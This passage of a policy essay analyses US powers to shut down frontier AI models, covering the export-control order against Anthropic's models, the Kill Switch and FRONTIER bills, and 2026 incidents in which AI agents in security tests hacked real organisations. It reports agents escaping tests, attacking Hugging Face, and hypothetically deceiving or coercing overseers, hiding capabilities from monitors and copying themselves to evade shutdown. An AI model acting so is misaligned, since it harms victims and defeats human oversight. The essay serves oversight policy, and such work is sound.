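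Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of the model's answers might themselves count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. This would support a ban on dangerous answers, but to support a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which is the factual question the two sides disputed. Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use, since the House passed a bill in January, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to cover it.

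Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies, who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria. Kessler told the House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

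No court has settled any of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down, arguing in part that it exceeded what Congress had authorised. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Kessler has since said that developers know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. A distant state that wants a dangerous model stopped therefore cannot be sure that this power would survive a court challenge, and one that has lost access to a model cannot be sure that a court would restore it.

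### Reactions abroad

No foreign government took part in the decision, and Christakis criticises Washington for not consulting its allies or giving them notice. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. The European Commission called for more technological sovereignty and warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder.

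Nearly all of these politicians were worried about losing access, but France's economy minister, Roland Lescure, also mentioned the danger of hostile use. In an exchange recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*, he told parliament that the model was very useful but extremely dangerous, because France's prosperity would suffer if someone used it against the country or if France lost access to it. His remedy was a French and European AI industry, and he pointed to €650 million in new public investment the prime minister had announced that morning.

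The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concedes that data centres on French soil might give France some leverage in negotiations but would not prevent Washington from cutting off American services. The council also notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from President Trump. Venezuela was under American sanctions, but in June close allies also lost access. The Decoder reports that European researchers disagree about what to do. Some want a large joint investment in European models, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

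Rival developers saw the order as an opportunity, and Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat three announcements as responses to it. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promised borderless access. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as free of the risk of export controls. Training a model takes longer than a few days, so the order probably changed how these developers sold their models more than what they built.

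Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch" against Europe, but Christakis, who teaches law in Grenoble, disagrees. The administration had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, and Americans lost it along with Europeans. He thinks the order singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act mainly serves to make companies produce things. No American agency can recall an AI model as it might a drug, a gap that bills introduced in July would address.

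This explanation is convincing for the letter of 12 June but less convincing for the exemption of 26 June, because by then the government was choosing who could have Mythos 5 back, and it chose American institutions. Semafor reported that foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

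### Who is protected when everyone loses access?

The order worked quickly because the models ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that such a service gives users abroad access to a capability, not possession of the technology. Once Anthropic ended access, nobody anywhere could use Fable 5 to attack a hospital in Lyon.

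The hospital had that protection because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. With a reliable check, Anthropic could have obeyed the letter and kept serving Americans. The hospital's security team would then have lost Fable 5, while a criminal in Ohio would have kept it. Christakis similarly complains that the order's wording shut out allied defenders but did nothing about American criminals. The table compares what happened with two narrower orders.

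| | Everyone loses access (June in practice) | Only foreigners lose access (June on paper) | Only users in one hostile state lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in the United States | Stopped | Not stopped, if American | Not stopped |
| Attacker in the hostile state | Stopped | Stopped, unless posing as an American | Stopped, unless posing as someone else |
| Hospital in France | Cut off | Cut off | Keeps access |
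| Hospital in the United States | Cut off | Keeps access | Keeps access |

The middle column is the worst for France, which would lose a defensive tool and remain exposed to any attacker with an American account. France might accept the first column for a few days in an emergency. It would presumably prefer the last column if the threat really came from one state.

Even cutting off every customer has limits. Anthropic found that other models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do, and those models kept running. Lutnick restricted foreigners' access to the model but did not order Anthropic to turn it off, so the company's American employees could lawfully have kept running it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later had no foreign customer to cut off, so an order like Lutnick's would probably have done nothing to stop them.

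Developers may become able to sort their users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality. A developer could ask for a passport when someone opens an account, much as banks do. Thieves would still get access with borrowed or stolen American identities, but ordinary users abroad would be easy to exclude.

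Such checks would let a later American government protect other countries with much less disruption. It could cut off users in a state that was attacking French hospitals while the hospitals kept the model they use to find security flaws in their own systems. But the same checks would let it cut off France during a trade dispute without affecting American users.

In June the Americans who had lost access put pressure on the government to restore it. An American company sued, American security executives signed the open letter, and members of Congress from both parties demanded explanations. Rozenshtein adds that the administration also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Foreign users benefited but had no say in the decision. If a future order cut off only foreign users, much of the domestic pressure would disappear. Some would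 remain, since American companies employ foreigners and developers want foreign customers. But a hospital in Lyon could wait much longer than nineteen days to regain access.

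## Would proposed US shutdown laws protect people abroad?

The Commerce Secretary used export-control law against Anthropic because no statute let an American official directly order a dangerous model stopped. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's complaint that the US has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for using it. On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the Secretary's order, House members introduced two bills that would set such a standard.

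Neither the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) nor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the latter as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Foreign governments can still use them to see what powers American lawmakers of both parties are prepared to create and whom those powers would protect.

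### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote this bill to cover large companies. It applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers it to outsiders. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. These tests don't depend on the company's nationality or the location of its data centres, so a Californian developer's model would stay covered if the developer moved it to Abu Dhabi.

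The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order once a "covered incident" has occurred. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, any of these would count:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
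- The model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Gaining access to its own weights without permission is one example.

Only the second item requires harm, so the Secretary could act against a model that had hidden its abilities but hurt nobody. However, the Secretary could not act until something on the list had happened. If a foreign intelligence service warned Washington that a model was about to attack its own country's power grid, the warning alone would not permit an order. The bill is therefore narrower than two descriptions of it suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, and Politico's *House AI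 ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes one over models the government considers too dangerous.

The Secretary would decide after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and "may" then order action in proportion to the incident, from suspending one account to shutting down the model. The company would have to preserve the weights, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. However, a company might not be able to carry out such an order in time.

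The maximum penalty would be $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for breaking the bill's other rules. $20 million is about fifteen days' revenue from the technology for the smallest company covered, but only about 15 percent of one day's revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year from it. The largest developers might therefore find it cheaper to pay than to stop, at least until the Attorney General obtained a court order.

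The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives no such rights to a hospital that loses its service, or to a government whose citizens died and whose request for an order the Secretary ignored.

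### The FRONTIER Act

Most of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 gives the power to stop a model to the Secretary of Commerce, who already holds the export-control powers used in June. The Secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement.

Section 8 applies to any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has no revenue threshold, so it would cover a company that had never sold anything. The Secretary could suspend a model's training, its developer's internal use of it, and public access to it. Internal use matters to people abroad because an agent running on its developer's own systems can attack a foreign network without any customer being involved.

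The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and it must be a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct:

- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
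- The model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition closely follows the one in California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53. That law covers what companies must disclose, so a high threshold does limited damage there. The same threshold is more worrying in a rule about when a government may intervene. But unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would let an official act on a warning before anything had happened.

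In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgment and without warning the developer if the danger left no time. A final order would need a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days. The Secretary could then renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to lift an order once its conditions were met or the danger had passed.

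Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison. The threat of prison would probably influence executives at the largest companies more than either bill's fines would.

An order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly joined in the prohibited activity, and by default it would extend to modified versions of the model. This could help in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and loses control of the resulting agent. The Kill Switch Act would probably not cover the firm, because it would earn too little, and the developer, which the Act does cover, would have no control over the copy. The firm might itself count as a developer under the FRONTIER Act, because the 10²⁶ figure includes both the original training and later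 fine-tuning.

### Do deaths abroad count?

On a plain reading, both bills count victims abroad the same as victims in the United States. The Kill Switch Act's definition refers to "individuals" and the FRONTIER Act's refers to "people", and neither restricts these words to Americans or to people on American soil.

A developer might argue against an order that American courts presume a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. This presumption should not help much when the model runs in Virginia, because the order would control what a company does in Virginia, even if deaths abroad were the reason for it. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *WesternGeco v. ION* (2018), where it let a patent holder recover profits lost abroad because the infringing act, shipping parts from the United States, occurred there. The developer's argument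 would be stronger if the computers were abroad too, although the Kill Switch Act expressly allows investigations outside the country.

The FRONTIER Act does not count risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" as catastrophic risks, and "lawful" presumably means lawful under American law. Foreign governments may care a great deal about this exclusion, because they could not expect section 8 to stop an American agency from using a frontier model to attack their networks.

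Harm abroad therefore probably counts under both bills, but neither requires the Secretary to act on it, because both use the word "may". In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A foreign government might therefore be unable to compel an order even if it proved that the conditions for one were met.

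### Fourteen deaths in a country without AI compute

Suppose an American shipping company has an AI agent collect port records. The agent uses a frontier model running in Virginia. To reach the records, the agent breaks into a network in a country with no AI compute and disables systems that three hospitals share. Fourteen patients die and the damage comes to $60 million. Neither the shipping company nor the developer intended any of this.

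The deaths are enough for the Kill Switch Act to apply, even though the damage is below $100 million, because the bill requires only one of its two thresholds. The Secretary could order the developer to suspend the shipping company's account, which would stop this agent without affecting other customers. If other copies were behaving the same way, the Secretary could shut down the whole model.

The Secretary would first have to learn of the incident. The developer has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and the bill gives the country's health ministry no way to report one itself. The FRONTIER Act has better reporting rules. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell a law-enforcement agency "with jurisdiction" if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act does not require that agency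 to be American, though a developer would most likely call the FBI. Members of the public could also file reports, apparently from any country. The department would have to review the developer's report, but it could ignore one from the ministry.

The ministry would probably never see the developer's report. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials with a specific need to know. It also lets the attorneys general of American states sign up to receive copies, so they could learn of the incident before the government of the country where the patients died.

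Section 8 is harder to use. It covers the agent's conduct, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far below the threshold. Because the test concerns future harm, the Secretary would need to find that the model might soon contribute to an incident nearly four times as deadly. The fourteen deaths at three small hospitals would be good evidence of that if the agent could reach a larger network. The developer would answer that it had closed the account and fixed the fault. The bill counts deaths and serious injuries together, so another 37 serious injuries would have put the incident over the threshold. Even then, the Secretary would have to show that the danger was continuing.

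Suppose instead that the hospitals had used the model to calculate drug doses, and its errors had killed the patients. The Kill Switch Act would still apply. Section 8 probably would not, however many people died, because a dosing error is not a cyberattack, murder and assault generally require intent, the bill's list does not include manslaughter, and the model would not have evaded anyone's control.

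In the most troubling variation, the developer is testing how well the model can hack, and the agent escapes onto the internet and disables the same hospitals. The Kill Switch Act counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The developer could argue that the agent was still carrying out its test. The government could reply that the hospitals were not part of any test, and that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agent had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the developer would still have a serious argument.

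This would be a strange result, because the bill gained momentum from a test that went wrong. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Lieu and Moran announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The printed text has a drafting stamp of 13 July, which may explain why the exclusion fits that incident so badly. A short amendment could fix this by counting any effect on a system whose owner had not agreed to the test.

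The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk has no such exclusion, and the act covers development and internal use. But it requires a risk to more than 50 people, so an agent that escaped from a test and killed 14 people could fall outside both bills.

| What happens abroad | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's hacking kills 14 people and does $60 million of damage | Order allowed | Order allowed only if a much larger incident is impending |
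| The same attack also seriously injures 37 people | Order allowed | Order allowed if the danger continues |
| Wrong drug doses kill 14 people | Order allowed | Probably no order |
| An agent escapes from a test and kills 14 people | Disputed | Order allowed only if a much larger incident is impending |
| A credible warning that an agent will soon attack and could kill 60 people | No order until an incident occurs | Order allowed |

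### If the order cuts off the hospital instead

The same bills could cut off a government that depends on American models. The Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on a shutdown order and no conditions for ending one. Some of its triggers are also very broad. A strict reading would let the Secretary shut down a widely used model over one minor case of pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, which current models sometimes do. The main protection against this is the requirement that action be proportionate, but only the company could ask a court to enforce it.

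When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the Homeland Security Act, which the bill would amend, defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States, so a hospital in Lyon would not qualify. Its managers would at least receive notice of an order, because the duty to notify users has no geographic limit.

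The FRONTIER Act would give foreign users more protection. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, the Secretary must publish final orders, and renewals need new reasons every 90 days. A French minister could read why a model had been withdrawn and what its developer had to do to restore it. Nobody in Paris could learn this from the letter to Anthropic, which was private. But provisional orders need not be published, and until a final order followed, courts could hear only constitutional claims against them. A cut-off as long as the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge considering whether it was justified.

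Section 8 also lets the Secretary restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons". The Secretary could use this to exclude only users in a hostile state, or to exclude all foreigners, as Lutnick's letter did on paper.

The FRONTIER Act might not prevent a repeat of June. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, and a developer could sue if they tried. But this limit would apply only to orders issued for that reason. A later Secretary could cite the risk of foreign military-intelligence use, as Lutnick did, or a trade dispute, and argue that section 8 did not apply.

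It is unclear whether Anthropic's defence in June, that other models could do what Fable 5 had done, would work under the FRONTIER Act. Under the Act, information that people can already find does not count, unless they can find it only in another general-purpose AI model. A developer could still argue that help anyone can get from a rival's chatbot is "publicly available", and that the risk therefore falls outside the definition. If that argument failed, the Secretary could shut down one company's model for an ability that several others shared, and the company's foreign customers would lose a service without becoming much safer.

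The two bills also conflict. Under the other bill, no other law could authorise an order on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly mentioned that bill's section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both unchanged, the Secretary of Homeland Security could probably act after the 14 hospital deaths but might lose the power if the agent was about to kill hundreds. One added sentence would fix this, but without it a foreign government would not know which American department to call.

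### California's order

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so the state can claim jurisdiction over them without relying on Congress. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the idea of a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order, N-9-26, gave agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for frontier models and ways to place independent verifiers inside AI companies. The governor's office has named outside experts to help (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

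California's executive order only orders recommendations. It does not require a developer to build a kill switch or allow an official to use one, so it is further from protecting people abroad than the two federal bills, which set out the powers they would grant. Newsom also called on the federal government to regulate AI more strictly (Cirrone, 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*).

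The FRONTIER Act would block part of this work by stopping states from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That would probably rule out California's independent verifiers. A duty to maintain a shutoff mechanism is not on that list, and the clause making section 8 exclusive binds only federal officials. California might therefore still be able to require a shutoff mechanism, but not independent checks that it works.

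A distant country could benefit from being able to ask California, as well as the federal government, for a shutdown. If the Secretary of Commerce declined to act after the hospital deaths, California officials might be more willing. But California could then also cut off the country's service, under rules that nobody has yet written.

### What critics and sponsors say

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Much of this criticism applies to the bills, which give the decision to different departments and differ on whether an official can act before an incident. The Kill Switch Act allows anything from suspending an account to terminating a model, with little guidance on choosing between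 them.

The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act on its own. The Act would require the Secretary to name the model, explain the danger, describe the restriction and set the conditions for lifting it. These duties would make the power more predictable for a hospital abroad, but they would not make it easier for the hospital to get an order issued. They would also give the Secretary an additional reason not to act, because every order would need a written justification while requests could be ignored without explanation.

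The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents the rogue systems behind the Kill Switch Act as science fiction and argues that a mandatory switch would itself cause a disaster. A switch that can stop a model everywhere is a tempting target for hackers, and a mistaken shutdown could hurt hospitals in many countries at once. But the companies can already withdraw their models worldwide, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The bill would require them to keep that ability and let the government order its use, so the extra danger comes mostly from bad orders and any new access the government's rules required.

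The sponsors answer that the danger has already arrived. Lieu told Reuters that the bill was urgent, common-sense legislation for a model that had escaped its guardrails. In August he added that advanced models were already hacking other companies without permission (Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). This is a good reason to create some power to stop a model, but it does not answer Klaassen and Frazier, who object to the terms on which officials would use that power. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They come closer to an answer by proposing a national framework based on risk, and Obernolte promises developers clear rules.

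### Why would an American official act for foreigners?

In a statement that Capitol Releases published, Obernolte also promised that the FRONTIER Act would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States the world leader in AI. Stopping a profitable American model after 14 deaths abroad would do little for the first aim if Americans were safe, and would work against the second. The Commerce Department also has a legal duty to promote American commerce.

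An official who stopped the model would face complaints from its developer, investors and American customers within hours, while the people who benefited would live and vote in another country. Both bills make this imbalance worse by requiring a report to Congress when the Secretary issues an order but not when the Secretary refuses a request. If the model later killed more people abroad, Congress might never learn that the foreign government had asked for help.

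The strongest motive for US officials to act would be fear that the same thing could happen in the United States. An agent that disables hospitals in Nairobi can probably do the same in Ohio. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Officials moved quickly against Fable 5, which had killed nobody, because they believed it threatened American security. It would therefore help a foreign government to present its disaster as a warning to Americans. This would work less well for harm that could not easily spread, such as a model that gave dangerous medical advice only in Swahili.

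Allies have additional ways to persuade the United States, which wants their intelligence, military bases and markets. The Kill Switch Act would also bring into the decision the Director of National Intelligence, who has reasons to value those relationships. A poor country with little that Washington needs would have to rely more on publicity or on the developer. A company that feared lawsuits and the loss of foreign customers might stop the model before any official decided what to do.

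One source of pressure in the FRONTIER Act does not depend on the victim's importance. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if they find that its poor safeguards create an imminent catastrophic risk. Deaths abroad would count toward that finding. But the verifiers would judge safeguards by a standard that weighs a model's risks against its expected benefits, so a very useful model could pass with risks that would make a less useful one fail. People in a country that used the model very little would share those risks but receive few of the benefits.

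The scope of the request may matter as much as who makes it. Shutting down a leading model could cost its developer a great deal of money, while suspending the shipping company's account would cost the developer almost nothing. Both bills allow such narrow orders. A health ministry that could identify the account behind the attack would have a fair chance of getting help, even from an official with little interest in its country. If the fault lay in the model itself, the ministry would need the Secretary to accept large losses at home to protect people abroad, and neither bill gives the Secretary much reason to do that.

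## Can a shutdown order be carried out in time?

Even if the Secretary decides to help the health ministry, the order still has to reach someone who can stop the shipping company's agent while it is doing harm. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the safety systems of refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become dangerous. A refinery's owner controls its shutdown equipment, but officials who want to stop an AI system first have to find out whom to contact.

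### Finding the right switch

Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials may need to know before they issue an order: where the incident is coming from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked.

In the hospital case, tracing the source would probably take the longest. The hospitals' records might show the internet addresses behind the attack, but those could belong to a data centre with thousands of customers. Its operator would have to find out which customer was using them, and that customer's agent might be sending requests to a model that another company runs elsewhere. The Secretary cannot name an account to suspend until someone has traced these connections.

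An official who has not traced the source can still order a stop, but only a broad one. The table gives a narrow and a broad stop at each of three levels. The network and hardware examples come from Feldgoise and colleagues.

| Level | Who can act | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Who else the broad stop affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Developer or cloud company | Suspend the shipping company's account | Withdraw the model from all customers | Everyone who uses the model, including hospitals abroad |
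| Network | Internet carriers or the data-centre operator | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Every service that uses those addresses |
| Hardware | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre | Every customer with work in the building |

If patients are dying and nobody knows which account is responsible, officials will be tempted to withdraw the whole model. A hospital in Lyon could then lose access to it because investigators in Virginia were slow to identify the account. If the investigators had also misidentified the model, the attack would continue.

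The right action also depends on the kind of incident. When a criminal uses a commercial model, the developer can cut off the account or a carrier can block the address. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the companies that control them. Officials will probably also know least about where such an agent is.

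### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues put cutting the electricity last among the possible responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. It becomes relevant only when the companies have failed to stop the system themselves. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to control a system that is acting by itself. The system may be using the company's own passwords and monitoring against it, or the people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

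These failures could plausibly all happen at once because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, a capable system could cause each of them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. They add that a hostile system would try to do so.

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's power quickly, because the rules for the American grid do not provide for disconnecting an industrial site in a hurry. The people who wrote those rules did not have in mind a data center that could endanger people thousands of miles away.

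The study identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty finding the building, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions involved. Backup power has already kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Cutting the network instead would require many private companies to act, and the legal powers to compel them are unsuitable, untested or both.

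If the companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court, where a judge could order an unwilling data-centre operator to turn off the machines. But this takes time, and Heatmap News reports that a rogue agent might copy itself elsewhere before the process is complete.

A person inside the building can usually stop the machines at once. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", since someone can just unplug a cable. The legal gap therefore matters when the operator refuses or nobody can reach it. Colgan and colleagues limit their argument to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

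That limit is a problem for a distant state. Fourteen deaths in its hospitals would be a national disaster for a small country, but officials in Washington would see them as a moderate emergency, the kind in which they wait for a court. The country's health ministry would depend heavily on the operator's goodwill.

Operators and developers have some reason to help, since few companies want to be responsible for patients' deaths. But Vermeer warns that stopping a system can disrupt a company's operations and weaken its competitive position, so companies have incentives not to use a kill switch even where they have one. A data centre that rents space to many firms would also have to consider its other tenants, some of which may run services that hospitals need.

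Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This is slightly unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the ability to halt their models. But the bill would probably not cover the mid-sized firm in their example, so the criticism is fair in that case.

### When the model runs in several countries

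A popular model may run on several companies' clouds in many countries. If the developer controls the service everywhere, it can end the service with one decision at its headquarters. Anthropic did this within hours in June, which is good evidence that a cooperative developer can withdraw a model from customers worldwide on the day it receives an order. But this was an easy case, because the models were not resisting and no other government ordered the company to keep them running.

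A shutdown would take longer if cloud companies or licensees ran their own copies of the model. Suppose three companies serve one model from data centres in six countries. The US government can give orders to an American parent company, which then has to instruct its foreign branches. Staff in those branches are subject to local law, and may have promised a local hospital continuous service or received a contrary order from a regulator. A branch manager who consults a lawyer first could easily delay the shutdown by a day. A foreign company with its own copy might do nothing until its own government told it to, and the model would keep running until then.

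Checking that the model has stopped is also harder abroad. American inspectors may not enter a data centre in Ireland without Irish consent, so the Secretary would have to trust the company or ask Irish officials to check. The Irish government might be willing to help, but someone would have to find the right official and explain the problem while the agent is still running.

Colgan and colleagues do not study international coordination, but they warn that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. If an agent can set itself up elsewhere before people can detect it and issue an order, turning off its original machines is unlikely to stop it. Vermeer calls doing any of this globally "an almost impossible thing to do", although he thinks local action would have been enough for the incidents so far.

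### How long the 2026 incidents lasted

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident while testing American models. These cases are the best available evidence on how quickly anyone notices and stops an attack by an AI agent.

| Who ran the test | When it happened | Known victims | Who noticed the intrusion first | Time until the tester knew |
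|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, plus accounts on other services | Hugging Face | About 9 days |
| Anthropic, with an outside partner | January | Unnamed | Anthropic | About 7 months |
| Anthropic, with the same partner | April onwards | Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months |
| Google, with an outside partner | May | Three unnamed companies | Not public | Not public |
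| Meta | Not public | One unnamed company | Not public | Not public |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Users of the software platform GitHub | AISI | About 3 days |

No government is known to have ordered a stop in any of these cases. The closest any public body came was when AISI ended its own tests.

OpenAI had the earliest warning. According to OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, the company took an affected system offline, made repairs and resumed such tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the public internet. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, over a weekend. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

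METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended early on 12 July. METR does not know why the runs ended, but it was certainly not because OpenAI had discovered the attack, since the company's own alert came on 19 July.

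Hugging Face, which is based in New York, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer because it was worried about its own data. Three days later, the two companies compared evidence and realised they were investigating the same incident. A hospital in Nairobi would have no such business relationship with OpenAI and might wait much longer for an answer.

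OpenAI then needed several more days to shut everything down. It stopped the active tests soon after investigating the alert, and by 23 July it had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down. On 25 July it stopped all remaining training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had identified only after the first shutdown. Although OpenAI was willing to act and owned the research environment, it took nine days after tracing the attack to stop the last known version. Withdrawing a public service is probably quicker than finding every research copy inside a company.

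Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. It notified the victims on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic reported in September that it had notified all the affected parties. It also agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

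Google took longer to go public. It confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said it had made sure the three companies knew and that the intrusions did no damage. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI developers not to disclose such a lapse.

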